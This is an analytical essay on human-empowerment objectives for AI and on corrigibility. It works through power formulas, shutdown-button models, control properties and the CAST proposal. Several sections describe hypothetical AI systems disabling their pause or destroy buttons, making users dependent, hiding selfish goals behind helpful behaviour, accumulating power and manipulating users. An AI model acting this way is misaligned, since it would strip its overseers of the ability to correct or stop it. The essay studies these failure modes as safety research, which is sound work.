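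Designers have to make several decisions before any formula for human empowerment produces a number. This includes channel capacity, which seems to avoid the problem because it refers only to actions, states and probabilities. Heitzig and Potham say their own measure relies mostly on the structure of the AI's world model and much less on what things in it mean to people. Their working hypothesis is that a system with no beliefs about anyone's actual goals can be useful as well as safe. Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) argues that easier ways of giving an AI good values deserve attention even if they are less ideal, because the best ways may be very difficult to implement. This is a reason to take an imperfect formula seriously.

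### Who counts as a person

A program can calculate channel capacity for anything whose outputs affect the world. In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell notes that this works even for an output that no agent controls. The designer therefore needs some other way to pick out the people. Cannell asked himself whether the AI would also serve animals, aliens, dead people and fictional characters, and answered "maybe yes", depending on how broadly it recognised agents. He also regards companies as agents, so a bakery might count in addition to its owner and staff.

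Whose power counts matters a great deal for Heitzig and Potham's combined measure P, which gives most weight to whoever has least power. Suppose the saver has 3 bits of power and her pet turtle has 1. If the turtle counts and ξ = 1, P is 0.68. One more bit for the turtle would raise P to 1.42, whereas even unlimited power for the saver could not raise it above 1, so an assistant that counted pets would devote much of its effort to the turtle.

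Births and deaths also cause problems. Everyone in the count adds a positive amount to the sum inside P, and a larger sum means a lower P. If the saver has 3 bits, her niece has 1, and a baby arrives with none, P falls from 0.68 to −0.70. Only a person with infinite power could be added without lowering P, so a system that maximised P would have a reason to discourage births. If it stopped counting people when they died, deaths would raise P, from 0.68 to 3 if the niece died before the baby was born. Counting the dead as people with no power would remove that incentive but strengthen the reason to discourage births, because everyone born eventually dies. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population ethics and about who counts as human to arise in very large settings, and leave them open.

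### Which goals count, and how finely to divide them

Heitzig and Potham require only that every state of the world belong to at least one goal on the list of possible goals. This condition is very weak. A list whose only entry was "anything at all" would meet it, and everyone would then have 0 bits of power whatever happened to them.

They suggest deriving a better list from language models, which already represent many of the things people want. This would use statistics about people in general and no data about the saver, so they hope it would limit the harm from being wrong about what she wants. But language models learn from what people write, so a goal that few people write about could be missing from the list. The assistant could then let the saver lose her chance of reaching that goal without recording any loss.

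The designer also has to decide where one goal ends and the next begins. Suppose the saver can reliably get either a bakery or a boat, and the boat comes in eight colours. The table shows her power with ζ = 2, ignoring delay.

| How the list treats boats | She picks the colour | The boatyard picks the colour at random |
|---|---|---|
| A boat of any colour is one goal | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each colour is a separate goal | 3.17 bits | 0.17 bits |

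Splitting the boat into eight goals, one per colour, raises her measured power if she controls the colour, because she can then attain nine goals. It lowers her measured power if chance decides the colour, because each colour then has a capability of ⅛, which squaring reduces to 1/64.

The division changes what an assistant would do for her. With the coarse list, losing the bakery would reduce her power from 1 bit to 0. With the fine list and a free choice of colour, losing the bakery would reduce it by only 0.17 bits. Losing the choice of colour would reduce it by 3 bits, so the assistant would let her lose the bakery to protect that choice.

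Designers can't correct this by giving the bakery more weight, because one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms forbids special weights for particular goals. They can express its importance only through how they divide the list. Listing eight boats and one bakery with equal weights treats the boats together as eight times as important as the bakery. Empowerment was supposed to make such value judgements unnecessary, and designers can easily make this one by accident.

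Heitzig and Potham recognise that uneven division could distort the measure and that someone could exploit this. They suggest instead making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list of goals. In the hallway with four reliable doors, a woman's power would then be log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, because the hallway also counts. But if the model also recorded which of ten chairs she chose in one of the rooms, her power would rise to log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. Whoever chooses the model's level of detail therefore decides which goals count. Heitzig and Potham had rejected single-state goals in their 2025 version, partly because the results would not change sensibly when someone added detail to the model.

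### How people behave

Heitzig and Potham's measure also depends on its model of how people behave. They say the only parts of the world model that depend heavily on meaning are those about people's habits and their expectations of one another.

An AI could in principle learn all this from observation, which would make it a matter of fact rather than values. But designers may also choose a model for the behaviour it produces in the AI. In the 2025 version, people are assumed to expect the AI to take the worst action it has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the AI to make promises, and that it isn't meant to be realistic.

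For example, suppose the assistant would pay for anything the saver ordered, while going to the bank herself would succeed 60% of the time. If the model assumes that she expects the worst, she goes to the bank, and her capability for each purchase is 0.6. A binding promise to pay would raise it to 1 and add about 1.5 bits to her power. If the model assumes that she already trusts the assistant, the promise adds nothing. The assistant therefore has a reason to make the promise only because the model assumes that she expects the worst, which is probably false.

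A model that underestimates her can also reduce the help she gets. When ζ = 2, the measure squares each capability, so raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the sum, but raising one from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. If the assistant learned its model of her habits from people who rarely start businesses, it might rate her chances with the bakery too low and put its effort into goals it rated as more achievable.

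### Adding up different people's power

A system that serves many people needs a way to compare them, which an assistant for one person doesn't. Cannell left open how to do this. He thought it might require an approximate theory of social decisions, or that treating humanity as one coordinated agent might be enough. Treating humanity as one agent would be risky, because humanity as a whole could have enormous power over the future even if one person made every decision.

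Heitzig and Potham instead combine individual power scores, again using axioms. They begin with conditions that determine the general form of the measure:

- The total depends only on how much power each person has, and not on who they are.
- It rises whenever anyone gains power.
- People whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which situation is better.
- Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing.

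Together these axioms require the system to apply one function, f, to each person's power, I, and add up the results. A further axiom says that discounting everyone's capabilities equally must not change which of two situations is better. That leaves three shapes for f. It can grow exponentially with I, which would favour giving more power to people who already have the most. It can be linear, which would count one bit of power the same whoever received it. Or it can level off towards a ceiling, as −2^(−ξI) does.

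Heitzig and Potham offer two ways to settle on the last shape. One is a principle from welfare economics, named after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. The other is that some losses to one person must be impossible to make up by any gain to someone who started with equal power. Either is enough. A final axiom requires that one person's power should still add up across independent parts of her life, and this brings in the logarithm. The result is the formula under which the assistant would pay for the niece's degree:

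P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

The measure strongly protects a person's last bit of power, meaning a free choice between two goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k people who start at 1 bit can make up for another person's fall from 1 bit to 0.

The proof needs only the sum inside P, which is smaller when people have more power. At the start, k + 1 people each contribute 2^(−ξ), so the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). After the loss, the person with 0 bits contributes 1, and the others contribute more than zero however powerful they become, so the new sum is greater than 1. If k + 1 is at most 2^ξ, the old sum was at most 1, so the change has made things worse. Her loss therefore outweighs any gain to one other person when ξ = 1, and any gains to up to seven others when ξ = 3.

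The protection stops abruptly. With ξ = 1 and two other people, the sum starts at 1.5. If the saver loses her last choice while each of the others goes from two options to five, the sum falls to 1 + ⅖, or 1.4, so the system would approve. She is least secure in a community where everyone else also has very little. If the others are already powerful, with 10 bits each, no gain to as many as 512 of them could justify taking away her last choice.

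ξ would have to be about 33 to protect one person's last bit against gains to eight billion others who have 1 bit each. At that value, someone with one bit less than everybody else would contribute more than eight billion times as much to the sum as any of them, so the system would focus almost entirely on the least powerful person alive. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they defend it on the grounds that every individual has some minimal rights.

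That defence is less convincing because the last bit doesn't always represent something important. A prisoner who can choose between two library books has 1 bit if the books are listed as separate goals, and none if they are listed as a single goal, "having something to read". In the first case, the rule would protect his choice of book as firmly as another person's choice between staying in a marriage and leaving it. The protection a right receives therefore depends on how finely someone divided the goals.

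The formula also omits some kinds of power. Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could measure what a group can achieve together, as when ten boat owners pay for a sea wall, but P uses only individual scores. They also did not study people's ability to affect one another's power, such as a landlord's ability to evict a tenant.

### The capability approach

Heitzig and Potham took inspiration from the economist Amartya Sen's *capability approach* to welfare. Sen argued that income and satisfaction are poor guides to how well someone's life is going, and that it is better to look at what she is able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but she has the option to eat. Satisfaction can also mislead because people who have been poor for a long time often learn to want less. An assistant that served only their stated wishes would do little for them,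 whereas one that measured their capabilities would find much to improve.

The two approaches differ over which capabilities matter. Sen focused on what people have reason to value, and he declined to fix a single list, partly because he thought communities should discuss the question for themselves. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list that includes bodily health and control over one's environment. Heitzig and Potham avoid such lists because they are difficult to compile, and instead count any condition that a person might conceivably desire.

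This avoids an argument about what is worth valuing, but it loses a distinction Sen thought essential. He held that three terrible options don't give someone as much freedom as three good ones. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, both sets give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, as long as the options are equally attainable. By that measure, a saver who could choose only which of three relatives she dislikes to live with would have as much power as one who could choose between the boat, the bakery and her niece's degree. To tell the two cases apart, the system would need to know something about what is good for her.

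### Writing the objective down and installing it

Once designers have settled all of this, they still have to build an AI that pursues the resulting objective. Franzmeyer and colleagues could do this easily because their simulation gave the training program the leader's location. Cannell doubts that their formula would work in a more realistic world without substantial changes. A capable AI would have to find the person and her possible actions within a model it had learned itself.

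Byrnes separated this problem from the others in a comment under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He had asked how to empower a pet turtle with a trillion dollars, and the puzzle made him somewhat sceptical that an AI would learn a robust concept of empowerment. He would prefer researchers to work out the formula now, invent a new word for it, and train the AI on many worked examples.

A formula gives answers about the turtle, but they may not be good ones. To maximise the turtle's channel capacity, someone could spend the money on machinery that changed a city in a different way each time the turtle moved its head. To increase its ability to reach goals, they would first need a list of turtle goals. If the list were warm rocks, lettuce and other turtles, providing them would use very little of the money. Byrnes's puzzle is therefore partly about learning a concept and partly about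 which goals belong on the list, and worked examples would help only if whoever wrote them had already decided which goals to include.

Byrnes was more worried about motivation, because an AI can understand a concept without caring about it. Cannell had suggested *correlation-guided proxy matching*, in which designers build in a simple signal that tends to occur with the right concept. As the AI learns, this correlation helps connect its motivation to the concept itself. Byrnes said he would remain very concerned until someone showed him the exact signal.

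His example was a person who feels bad when she learns that someone else is helpless. She can get rid of the feeling by helping, by not thinking about it, or by no longer seeing the other person as someone who matters. An AI that learned to avoid signs of human helplessness could do so in similar ways. The last would change who counts as a person after the designers thought they had settled that question.

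Cannell, who wants to make empowerment the AI's core objective, agreed that connecting an objective to the right part of a learned model is a fundamental problem. He called proxy matching his "current best vague guess" about how the brain solves it, and replied that a selfish AI would face the same problem.

This reply is fair as a comparison between objectives, because happiness and justice would be at least as hard to install. It is less reassuring about safety, because training that fails to install human empowerment may still produce a capable AI that pursues something else, such as a signal that matched people's power only during training. The formula's simplicity would not help people unless they could correct that AI later.

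### Mixing power with learned goals

Cannell's combination of learned short-term values and long-term power reduces the work of value loading, because the model of a person's values has to be accurate only for the near future. But the designer still has to choose the cutoff between short and long term, and decide how to weigh satisfying the person's wishes against increasing their power.

The middle ground that Heitzig and Potham suggest, in which the system learns her goals, needs no such cutoff. The system's starting probabilities for her goals are its *prior*. With the current probabilities as weights, her power becomes

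I = log₂ (sum of w × C^ζ over all possible goals)

where w is the current probability that she has a given goal. If every goal has the same weight, the system behaves like the original one. If nearly all the weight is on one goal, it behaves much like an assistant that serves that goal, as in an assistance game where the AI has finished learning. Designers can choose a point in between by adjusting how fast the system learns and how fast it forgets.

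Forgetting allows for changes of mind. Suppose the saver has ordered the boat twice, and the system now gives it a weight of 98.8% and the bakery 1.2%. If the weights moved a tenth of the way back towards equality each month, the boat's weight would fall to about 64% after a year without further evidence. That would be sensible if she had never managed to buy it and might have lost interest. But if she had asked the assistant to save for a boat and expected it to remember, she would have to keep repeating herself. Choosing the rate of forgetting is therefore another value judgement, because it determines how long her instructions influence the system.

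The mixture also keeps a feature of the original measure that can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a dealer's offer on the boat expires tonight while the saver is on a flight, and the assistant can't reach her. It thinks there is a 25% chance that she wants the boat and a 75% chance that she wants one of several other things. If she wants one of those other things and the assistant keeps the money, she will have a 50% chance of getting it. Buying the boat has a 25% chance of giving her what she wants and waiting has a 37.5% chance, so the assistant should wait.

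With ζ = 2, the system buys the boat, because the weighted sum is 0.25 if it buys and 0.75 × 0.5², or about 0.19, if it waits. The preference for reliable goals, which seemed harmless when the system had no information about her, now makes it spend her savings on a boat she probably doesn't want. Setting ζ to 1 would solve this, but Heitzig and Potham's axioms require a higher value. Designers who wanted the system to learn would have to reconsider that requirement.

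Learning also makes the original list of goals more important. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, includes among its open questions what prior a value-learning AI should start with and what should count as evidence. In Du and colleagues' block world, the goal-guessing assistant often failed when the true goal was missing from its list. A pure empowerment system with an incomplete list might still protect the missing goal by accident, since keeping money available helps with most things. A system that learns would give more weight to whichever listed goal best fitted her behaviour, and might spend the money on that.

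Learning solves the problem of conversion when the system has identified the goal correctly, as it did after the saver confirmed her order for the boat. But the errors that empowerment was meant to avoid return when they do the most harm. If an assistant that knows nothing of her goals wrongly holds back, the saver usually still has her money and can ask again, whereas if an assistant buys a boat because it has learned her goals wrongly, the money is gone.

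Designers could reduce this risk by requiring better evidence for purchases that are harder to undo. The assistant might order flour because the saver usually buys it on Fridays, but wait for an explicit instruction before buying a boat. Heitzig and Potham's other suggestion, in which learned goals direct the system and power only sets a limit, would also reduce the damage from any single wrong guess. Under either arrangement, power would no longer determine what the assistant does with her money, but designers could still use it to decide how sure the assistant must be before it acts.

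## Correction, pausing and shutdown

No matter how sure an assistant must be before it acts, it can still be wrong, and the saver would then need to correct it or switch it off. Cannell writes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts such correction, is useful only if the AI starts out with the wrong objective, so it adds nothing if human empowerment is already sufficient. He is less sure that this holds for designs that mix empowerment with learned human values, although he recommends such a mixture.

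JenniferRM, the commenter who imagined ending a very long life, disagreed, because someone who had to overpower the AI or bargain with it would need corrigibility after all. She thought the same problem would arise over much smaller matters than death, since an AI that maximises her power would resist any reduction in it, however slight. Cannell replied that the AI would already aim to give her more choice, but, as with the boat, that doesn't mean it would accept the choice she makes.

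Heitzig and Potham hope that a system will accept correction because the ability to correct it is part of people's power. They used a small model with two buttons to examine when this would happen.

### A pause button and a destroy button

In the model, a person has y bits of power when the system is helping her and x bits when it isn't. She has two buttons, one that pauses the system until she presses it again and one that destroys it. While running, the system can disable either button. Each working button adds one bit to her power, because she can choose whether to use it. The system assigns probability p to her having it on pause at each step and probability q to her destroying it. It always takes the action with the highest score.

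Suppose the assistant's help raises the saver's power from 5 bits to 8. If the assistant disables both buttons, she has 8 bits all the time. If the pause button works, she has 9 bits while the assistant is running and 6 during a pause. The button therefore gives her one more bit most of the time and two fewer whenever she uses it. If she destroys the assistant, she has 5 bits forever.

Heitzig and Potham conclude that the system will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because the loss from destruction is permanent. It leaves the destroy button working only if the user is very unlikely to press it. It also disables the pause button if she is likely enough to press it, or would lose enough power by pausing the system. In their 2025 version, they had already warned that a system might disable its pause button if it believed it was greatly empowering people.

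For a person with 100 bits of power with the system and 90 without it, they calculate that the pause button stays on if p is below about 1/11. But this figure doesn't follow from their own definition of long-term power. Their proof scores y bits as −y^(−ξη), whereas the formula for L gives −2^(−ξηy). With the formula for L, and with ξη and ρ both equal to 1, the system leaves the pause button on if

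(1 − γp) × 2^−(y+1) + γp × 2^−(x+1) < 2^−y

The left side is her average powerlessness with a working button, and the right side is her powerlessness without one. The condition simplifies to

p < 1 / [γ × (2^(y−x) − 1)]

In the example with 100 and 90 bits, the limit is then about one in a thousand.

The table shows how the limit depends on how much power the system's help adds, for a discount factor of 0.99. One column uses a plain discounted sum of power instead of L. The last column assumes she never uses the pause button.

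| Bits added by the system's help (y − x) | Largest share of time on pause it accepts, using L | The same, using a plain sum | Largest chance of destruction per step it accepts, using L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | 1 in 600 |
| 2 | 34% | 51% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 3 | 14% | 34% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 20% | 1 in 12,500 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 400,000 |

If the assistant's help is worth 3 bits, the saver could pause it one day in seven. At 4 bits, the assistant would disable the button to prevent pauses that frequent. At 10 bits, it would tolerate less than nine hours of pauses a year.

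The two middle columns differ because L penalizes uneven power. This penalty protects people from periods of powerlessness, but it also makes the system less likely to stop, because L counts a pause as one of those periods.

In the model, the chance that the saver presses a button doesn't depend on how well the system is working, but real people often press an off switch because something has gone wrong. The system also estimates x and y itself. Suppose the assistant estimates that it adds 5 bits while its investments are steadily losing the saver's money. It would expect her to pause it often, so it would disable the button when she most needed it.

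An assistance game handles this better, because the AI can treat her pressing the button as evidence that it has made a mistake. But *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) points out that, although such an AI has a reason to follow someone who always gives the right instructions, it may ignore a person who makes mistakes. It may also resist correction if it started with inaccurate beliefs about what the person wants.

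### Growing dependence

The gap between y and x can widen because the system becomes more helpful or because the person becomes less able to manage without it. After 20 years with an assistant, the saver may have forgotten how to file a tax return or which account pays the mortgage. Her measured power stays high while the assistant is running, but each skill she loses makes a pause more harmful and gives the assistant more reason to prevent one.

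The assistant also has little reason to keep her skills up. Her dependence leads the assistant to disable both buttons. It then expects to run forever, so x no longer affects its score. Teaching her to do her own taxes would gain it nothing, unless the lessons also helped her while it was running.

As a precaution, Heitzig and Potham have the system assume that it might fail at any step, which would restore that reason. They require the assumed chance of failure per step to be greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so it must be more than 1% if γ is 0.99. At that rate, much of the future that counts in the system's objective comes after the system's expected failure.

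Suppose the saver has 8 bits with the assistant (y) and 3 without it (x), and the assistant assumes a 2% chance of permanent failure at each step. About two-thirds of the weight in its score then falls on the time after the failure. With the same settings as before, teaching her something that raises x by one bit would increase L by 0.98 bits, while giving her extra help that raises y by one bit would increase L by 0.01 bits. Without the assumed failures, the lesson would add nothing and the extra help would add a full bit.

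The lessons would also make the assistant easier to pause. If she learned enough to narrow the gap from 5 bits to 3, it would accept being paused 14% of the time, up from 3.3%.

Heitzig and Potham also sketch a more drastic version, in which the model includes a chance that the system becomes corrupt and starts to minimise people's power. This could give the system a reason to leave the destroy button working, as long as it expected people to notice the corruption and press the button. In both versions, the system plans around a failure rate that its designers chose to get the behaviour they wanted. If each step is a day, a 2% rate means the system expects to break down after about 50 days. A system that learned its own model of the world might discover that this rate was far too high, and its designers would have to stop it from correcting the figure.

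Dependence on this scale is one form of *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence as AI systems make more and more of their decisions. Heitzig and Potham give it as part of their motivation, citing a 2025 position paper in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues call it an existential risk to humanity. The button model suggests how it could happen even under an objective designed to prevent it. The saver might hand over her tax return one year, her budget the next, and her investments the year after. Each step could raise her measured power, and the assistant would never have to take anything from her by force.

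A system that served a whole town would be harder still to pause. The combined measure P gives more weight to people with less power, so the residents who would be most helpless during a pause would count the most. The system could disable everyone's pause button for the sake of a few residents who couldn't manage without the system.

### What it takes to be in control

Carey and Everitt try to define exactly what it means for a person to be in control of an AI, building on a 2015 definition of corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues. Under that definition, a corrigible AI accepts correction without manipulating or deceiving people, tends to repair or report broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it even when it builds new systems.

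Their example is a chatbot that its developers have trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It makes two decisions. It chooses what to say, which may influence whether she asks it to stop. If she does ask, it chooses whether to stop or to open a new chat window and carry on. Carey and Everitt require three properties:

- *Obedience*: the system shuts down whenever she asks, even in circumstances where it didn't expect her to.
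- *Vigilance*: she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would be better off with the system off. The system has to make sure that she is vigilant, for example by not deceiving her.
- *Caution*: shutting the system down would not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of wellbeing.

They prove that a system with all three properties benefits her on average, or at least does no harm. She asks it to stop if letting it continue would be worse for her than a shutdown, and it stops. So if it continues, she is at least as well off as she would be after a shutdown. Caution ensures that a shutdown isn't harmful overall, so the average outcome can't be either.

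Caution is needed because a system could obey every request to shut down and never deceive anyone, yet still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the assistant held the only passwords to the saver's accounts, she might never switch it off, however vigilant she was. Growing dependence creates this situation, which is why a working off switch isn't enough.

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems, proposed a different test, *non-obstruction*, in 2020. In Carey and Everitt's version, designers specify a set of goals a person might have and how she would behave with each one. The system passes if, for every goal in the set, she does at least as well with the system on as with it off.

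This is stricter than maximising power, because a gain for one goal can't make up for a loss to another. Suppose that without the assistant, the saver has an 80% chance of getting a boat if she tries and a 30% chance of opening a bakery. One of the assistant's plans would change these figures to 10% and 100%. With ζ = 2 and ignoring delay, her individual power would rise from −0.45 bits to 0.01, so an assistant that maximised her power would carry out the plan. Non-obstruction forbids it, because she would be worse off if she wanted the boat.

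Non-obstruction also protects her ability to use up her power, as long as the set includes the goal she uses it for. The assistant may not cancel a payment she makes at the bank, because she could have bought the boat if the assistant were off. But it may decline to pay the seller for her, since that leaves her no worse off than she would be without an assistant.

Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction for every change of goals that leaves the person vigilant. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's suggestion that corrigibility might be the only way to avoid obstructing people. But non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so an assistant could still count as non-obstructive after making the saver so dependent on it that almost anything was better than switching it off.

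An AI that learned exactly what a person wanted could still fail the test. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she said. She gets the right result, but if her goals changed and she simply wanted the chatbot to obey her, it would still disobey.

### Removing the reason to resist

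One way to produce these properties is *utility indifference*. The designers give the system a compensating reward when someone tells it to shut down, and set the reward so that the system gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the order. This would remove the assistant's reason to disable its pause button, but might not give it a reason to repair a broken one. Carey and Everitt note that such a system may also build other systems that people can't switch off. A refinement called *causal indifference* has the system prepare for a shutdown order without trying to influence whether the order comes. But it gives the system no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to give the order.

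*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to modify nearly any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates. The system predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent updates at no cost, and it acts to maximise that predicted reward without looking further ahead. Because the prediction assumes that preventing updates is free, the system gains nothing by trying to prevent them. Hudson reports that the method produced corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and in language models that received the modified goal in their prompts.

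Designers could in principle apply this method to human empowerment. The assistant would then have no reason to resist an update that made it more willing to spend. But the saver might still forget how to manage her own money, which could make her reluctant to switch the assistant off.

Carey and Everitt propose letting the system maximise any reward, provided it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. No amount of reward can justify breaking one of these conditions, so control ranks above every other aim. The reward could be human power, in which case the saver's assistant would work to increase her options but would still shut down when she told it to, however many bits of power she lost as a result.

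Carey and Everitt acknowledge a serious difficulty with this proposal. Whether someone is vigilant and whether a shutdown would harm her depend on what is really good for her. A system can't check these conditions exactly without knowing her values, and designers who could supply those values would have much less need for her instructions. Carey and Everitt hope approximations will be good enough. They suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan or using tools that detect when a system is lying for vigilance, and penalizing large or irreversible effects for caution.

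The designers also have to define what shutting down means. If an AI runs an electricity network, cutting the AI's power could be dangerous, and if it has passed its work to other systems, doing so may achieve nothing. A system that meets all the conditions could still refuse to buy the boat, because the conditions require it to obey only orders to shut down.

### Making correction the only goal

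*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an AI that follows a person's other orders too. The proposal, known as CAST, makes corrigibility the whole objective. The AI's only aim is to empower a chosen person or group, the *principal*, to understand, guide, correct and control it. In the button analysis, which Potham also co-wrote, corrigibility is instead expected to follow from a broader objective. CAST builds on posts that Max Harms published in 2024.

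In CAST, the power that matters is mainly the principal's power over the AI, which leads to quite different behaviour. If the principal were running out of food, a CAST assistant might suggest a trip to the shop, but it wouldn't go on its own initiative. If she orders it to switch itself off, it recognises that it can't help her while it's off, but it treats a quick shutdown as part of her power to correct it, so it stops without protest.

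The principal can also use up her power in ways the AI wouldn't choose. In one example, she tells the AI to throw away all the food in her pantry, and Potham and Harms count it as a failure if the AI donates the unexpired tins to a food bank instead. They explain why with an example about drawing cats. Cat pictures don't increase her power, but she corrects the AI partly by giving it orders, so an AI that disobeyed even once would disempower her. By this reasoning, the saver would get her boat, though the AI would probably warn her and ask a question or two first.

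This avoids the problem in which delay always scored higher than obedience. But Potham and Harms reach their answer through examples, and a formula for the same objective might give a different one. One step in their proposed research is to design a formal measure of corrigibility.

In another example, a principal gets drunk every Friday, which makes her less able to correct the AI, at least for the evening. The AI could drug her without her consent so that she stopped wanting to drink, and it predicts that she would later be glad. It decides not to because doing so might shift power from her to itself. Instead, it suggests that she stop drinking, offers her the drug openly, and accepts her refusal. An AI that maximised her power would have a reason to drug her without her consent.

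An AI this obedient can do serious harm when ordered to. In another example, the principal orders the AI to kill a burglar. The AI warns her that this can't be undone and suggests disabling him instead, but when she insists, it kills him. Potham and Harms also count it as a failure if the AI refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. They therefore call for certifying principals, audits, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal says. Such limits would make the system safer for everyone else, but they are hard to reconcile with making correction the AI's only goal.

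A principal can give up some of her power over the AI. If she tells it to treat her friend Harry as a second principal, it warns her that this seems a bad idea and then obeys. But the AI won't remove a principal unless all of them agree, so she couldn't later remove Harry without his consent.

CAST is a research plan that relies on some untested hopes. Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because an AI that wanted to be correctable would also want to become better at being correctable. They propose testing whether corrigibility persists as models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. They define the behaviour mainly through dozens of short stories labelled "true" or "false", and use the invented word "anapartistic" because language models have distracting associations with "corrigibility".

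Some of the labels are hard to predict. The AI should remove a rusty nail from the garage wall in case it injures the principal, but it shouldn't buy her groceries in case she goes hungry, even though both would help her stay fit to correct it. A model would have to learn such distinctions from the examples.

### Telling helpful systems from selfish ones

Cannell's claim that the right objective makes corrigibility unnecessary is of little use unless people can tell whether an AI has that objective. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* itself gives a strong reason to think they couldn't. An AI that wants power for people and one that wants it for itself would both begin by gathering knowledge and resources. Cannell expects the helpful one to spend much of its early effort improving itself, because a more capable AI can do more for people. He writes that it may be very difficult to tell the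 two apart by what they do or say, and that this is probably bad news.

Suppose the saver thinks her assistant is equally likely to be helpful or selfish. If both kinds would behave identically for the first five years, good service during that time should leave her estimate at 50%. By the time their behaviour differed, a selfish assistant might be too powerful to stop. Cannell suggests testing AIs in closed simulations, where the difference might appear sooner, and using tools that reveal how an AI reaches its decisions. Until such methods are reliable, people would need to be able to correct the AI even if its objective was in fact right.

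If the assistant's objective were human power, people couldn't tell from how it treated its off switch whether it was serving the saver or itself. Heitzig and Potham's system might disable the switch for the saver's benefit, and a selfish system might leave it alone as long as it expected nobody to use it. If the designers had instead built the assistant to accept every shutdown, a disabled switch would be clear evidence that something had gone wrong. A practical advantage of making correction a firm rule is that people can check for one kind of violation without working out the system's motives.

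A system with the right objective could also become much more powerful than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham call this "inadvertent power seeking". In their example, the system does research and tells people everything it finds, but only the system understands some of the results well enough to use them. Their measures count only human power, so a discovery that gave a person one bit of power and the system 20 bits would count as a gain of one bit. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem, since people would gain power too.

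The 20 bits do matter for correction. They are harmless while the system's objective is right and people can rely on it. But if the designers had left an important goal off the list, the 20 bits would make the system much better able to act on their mistake and to prevent them from fixing it. Salge and Polani's observation about shared worlds also applies, since the system and the saver can't both fully control whether the system keeps running.

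Potham and Harms try to limit this growth directly by saying that a corrigible AI should acquire resources only as its principal directs. They count it as a failure if she asks for a video game and the AI starts researching new computer designs so that it can think better. Yet they accept an AI that spends its free time on low-impact research meant to make its principal rich, as long as it tells her, so the boundary between the two is a matter of judgement.

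Designers who wanted the system to maximise human power could set a similar limit by requiring it to get permission before acquiring more computing power, money or access. The limit would slow its help, so by its own measure of human power, the limit would look like a loss to the people it served. The system would therefore have a reason to argue against the limit, and the people deciding whether to lift it would have to judge the arguments of a system that might understand the subject better than they did.
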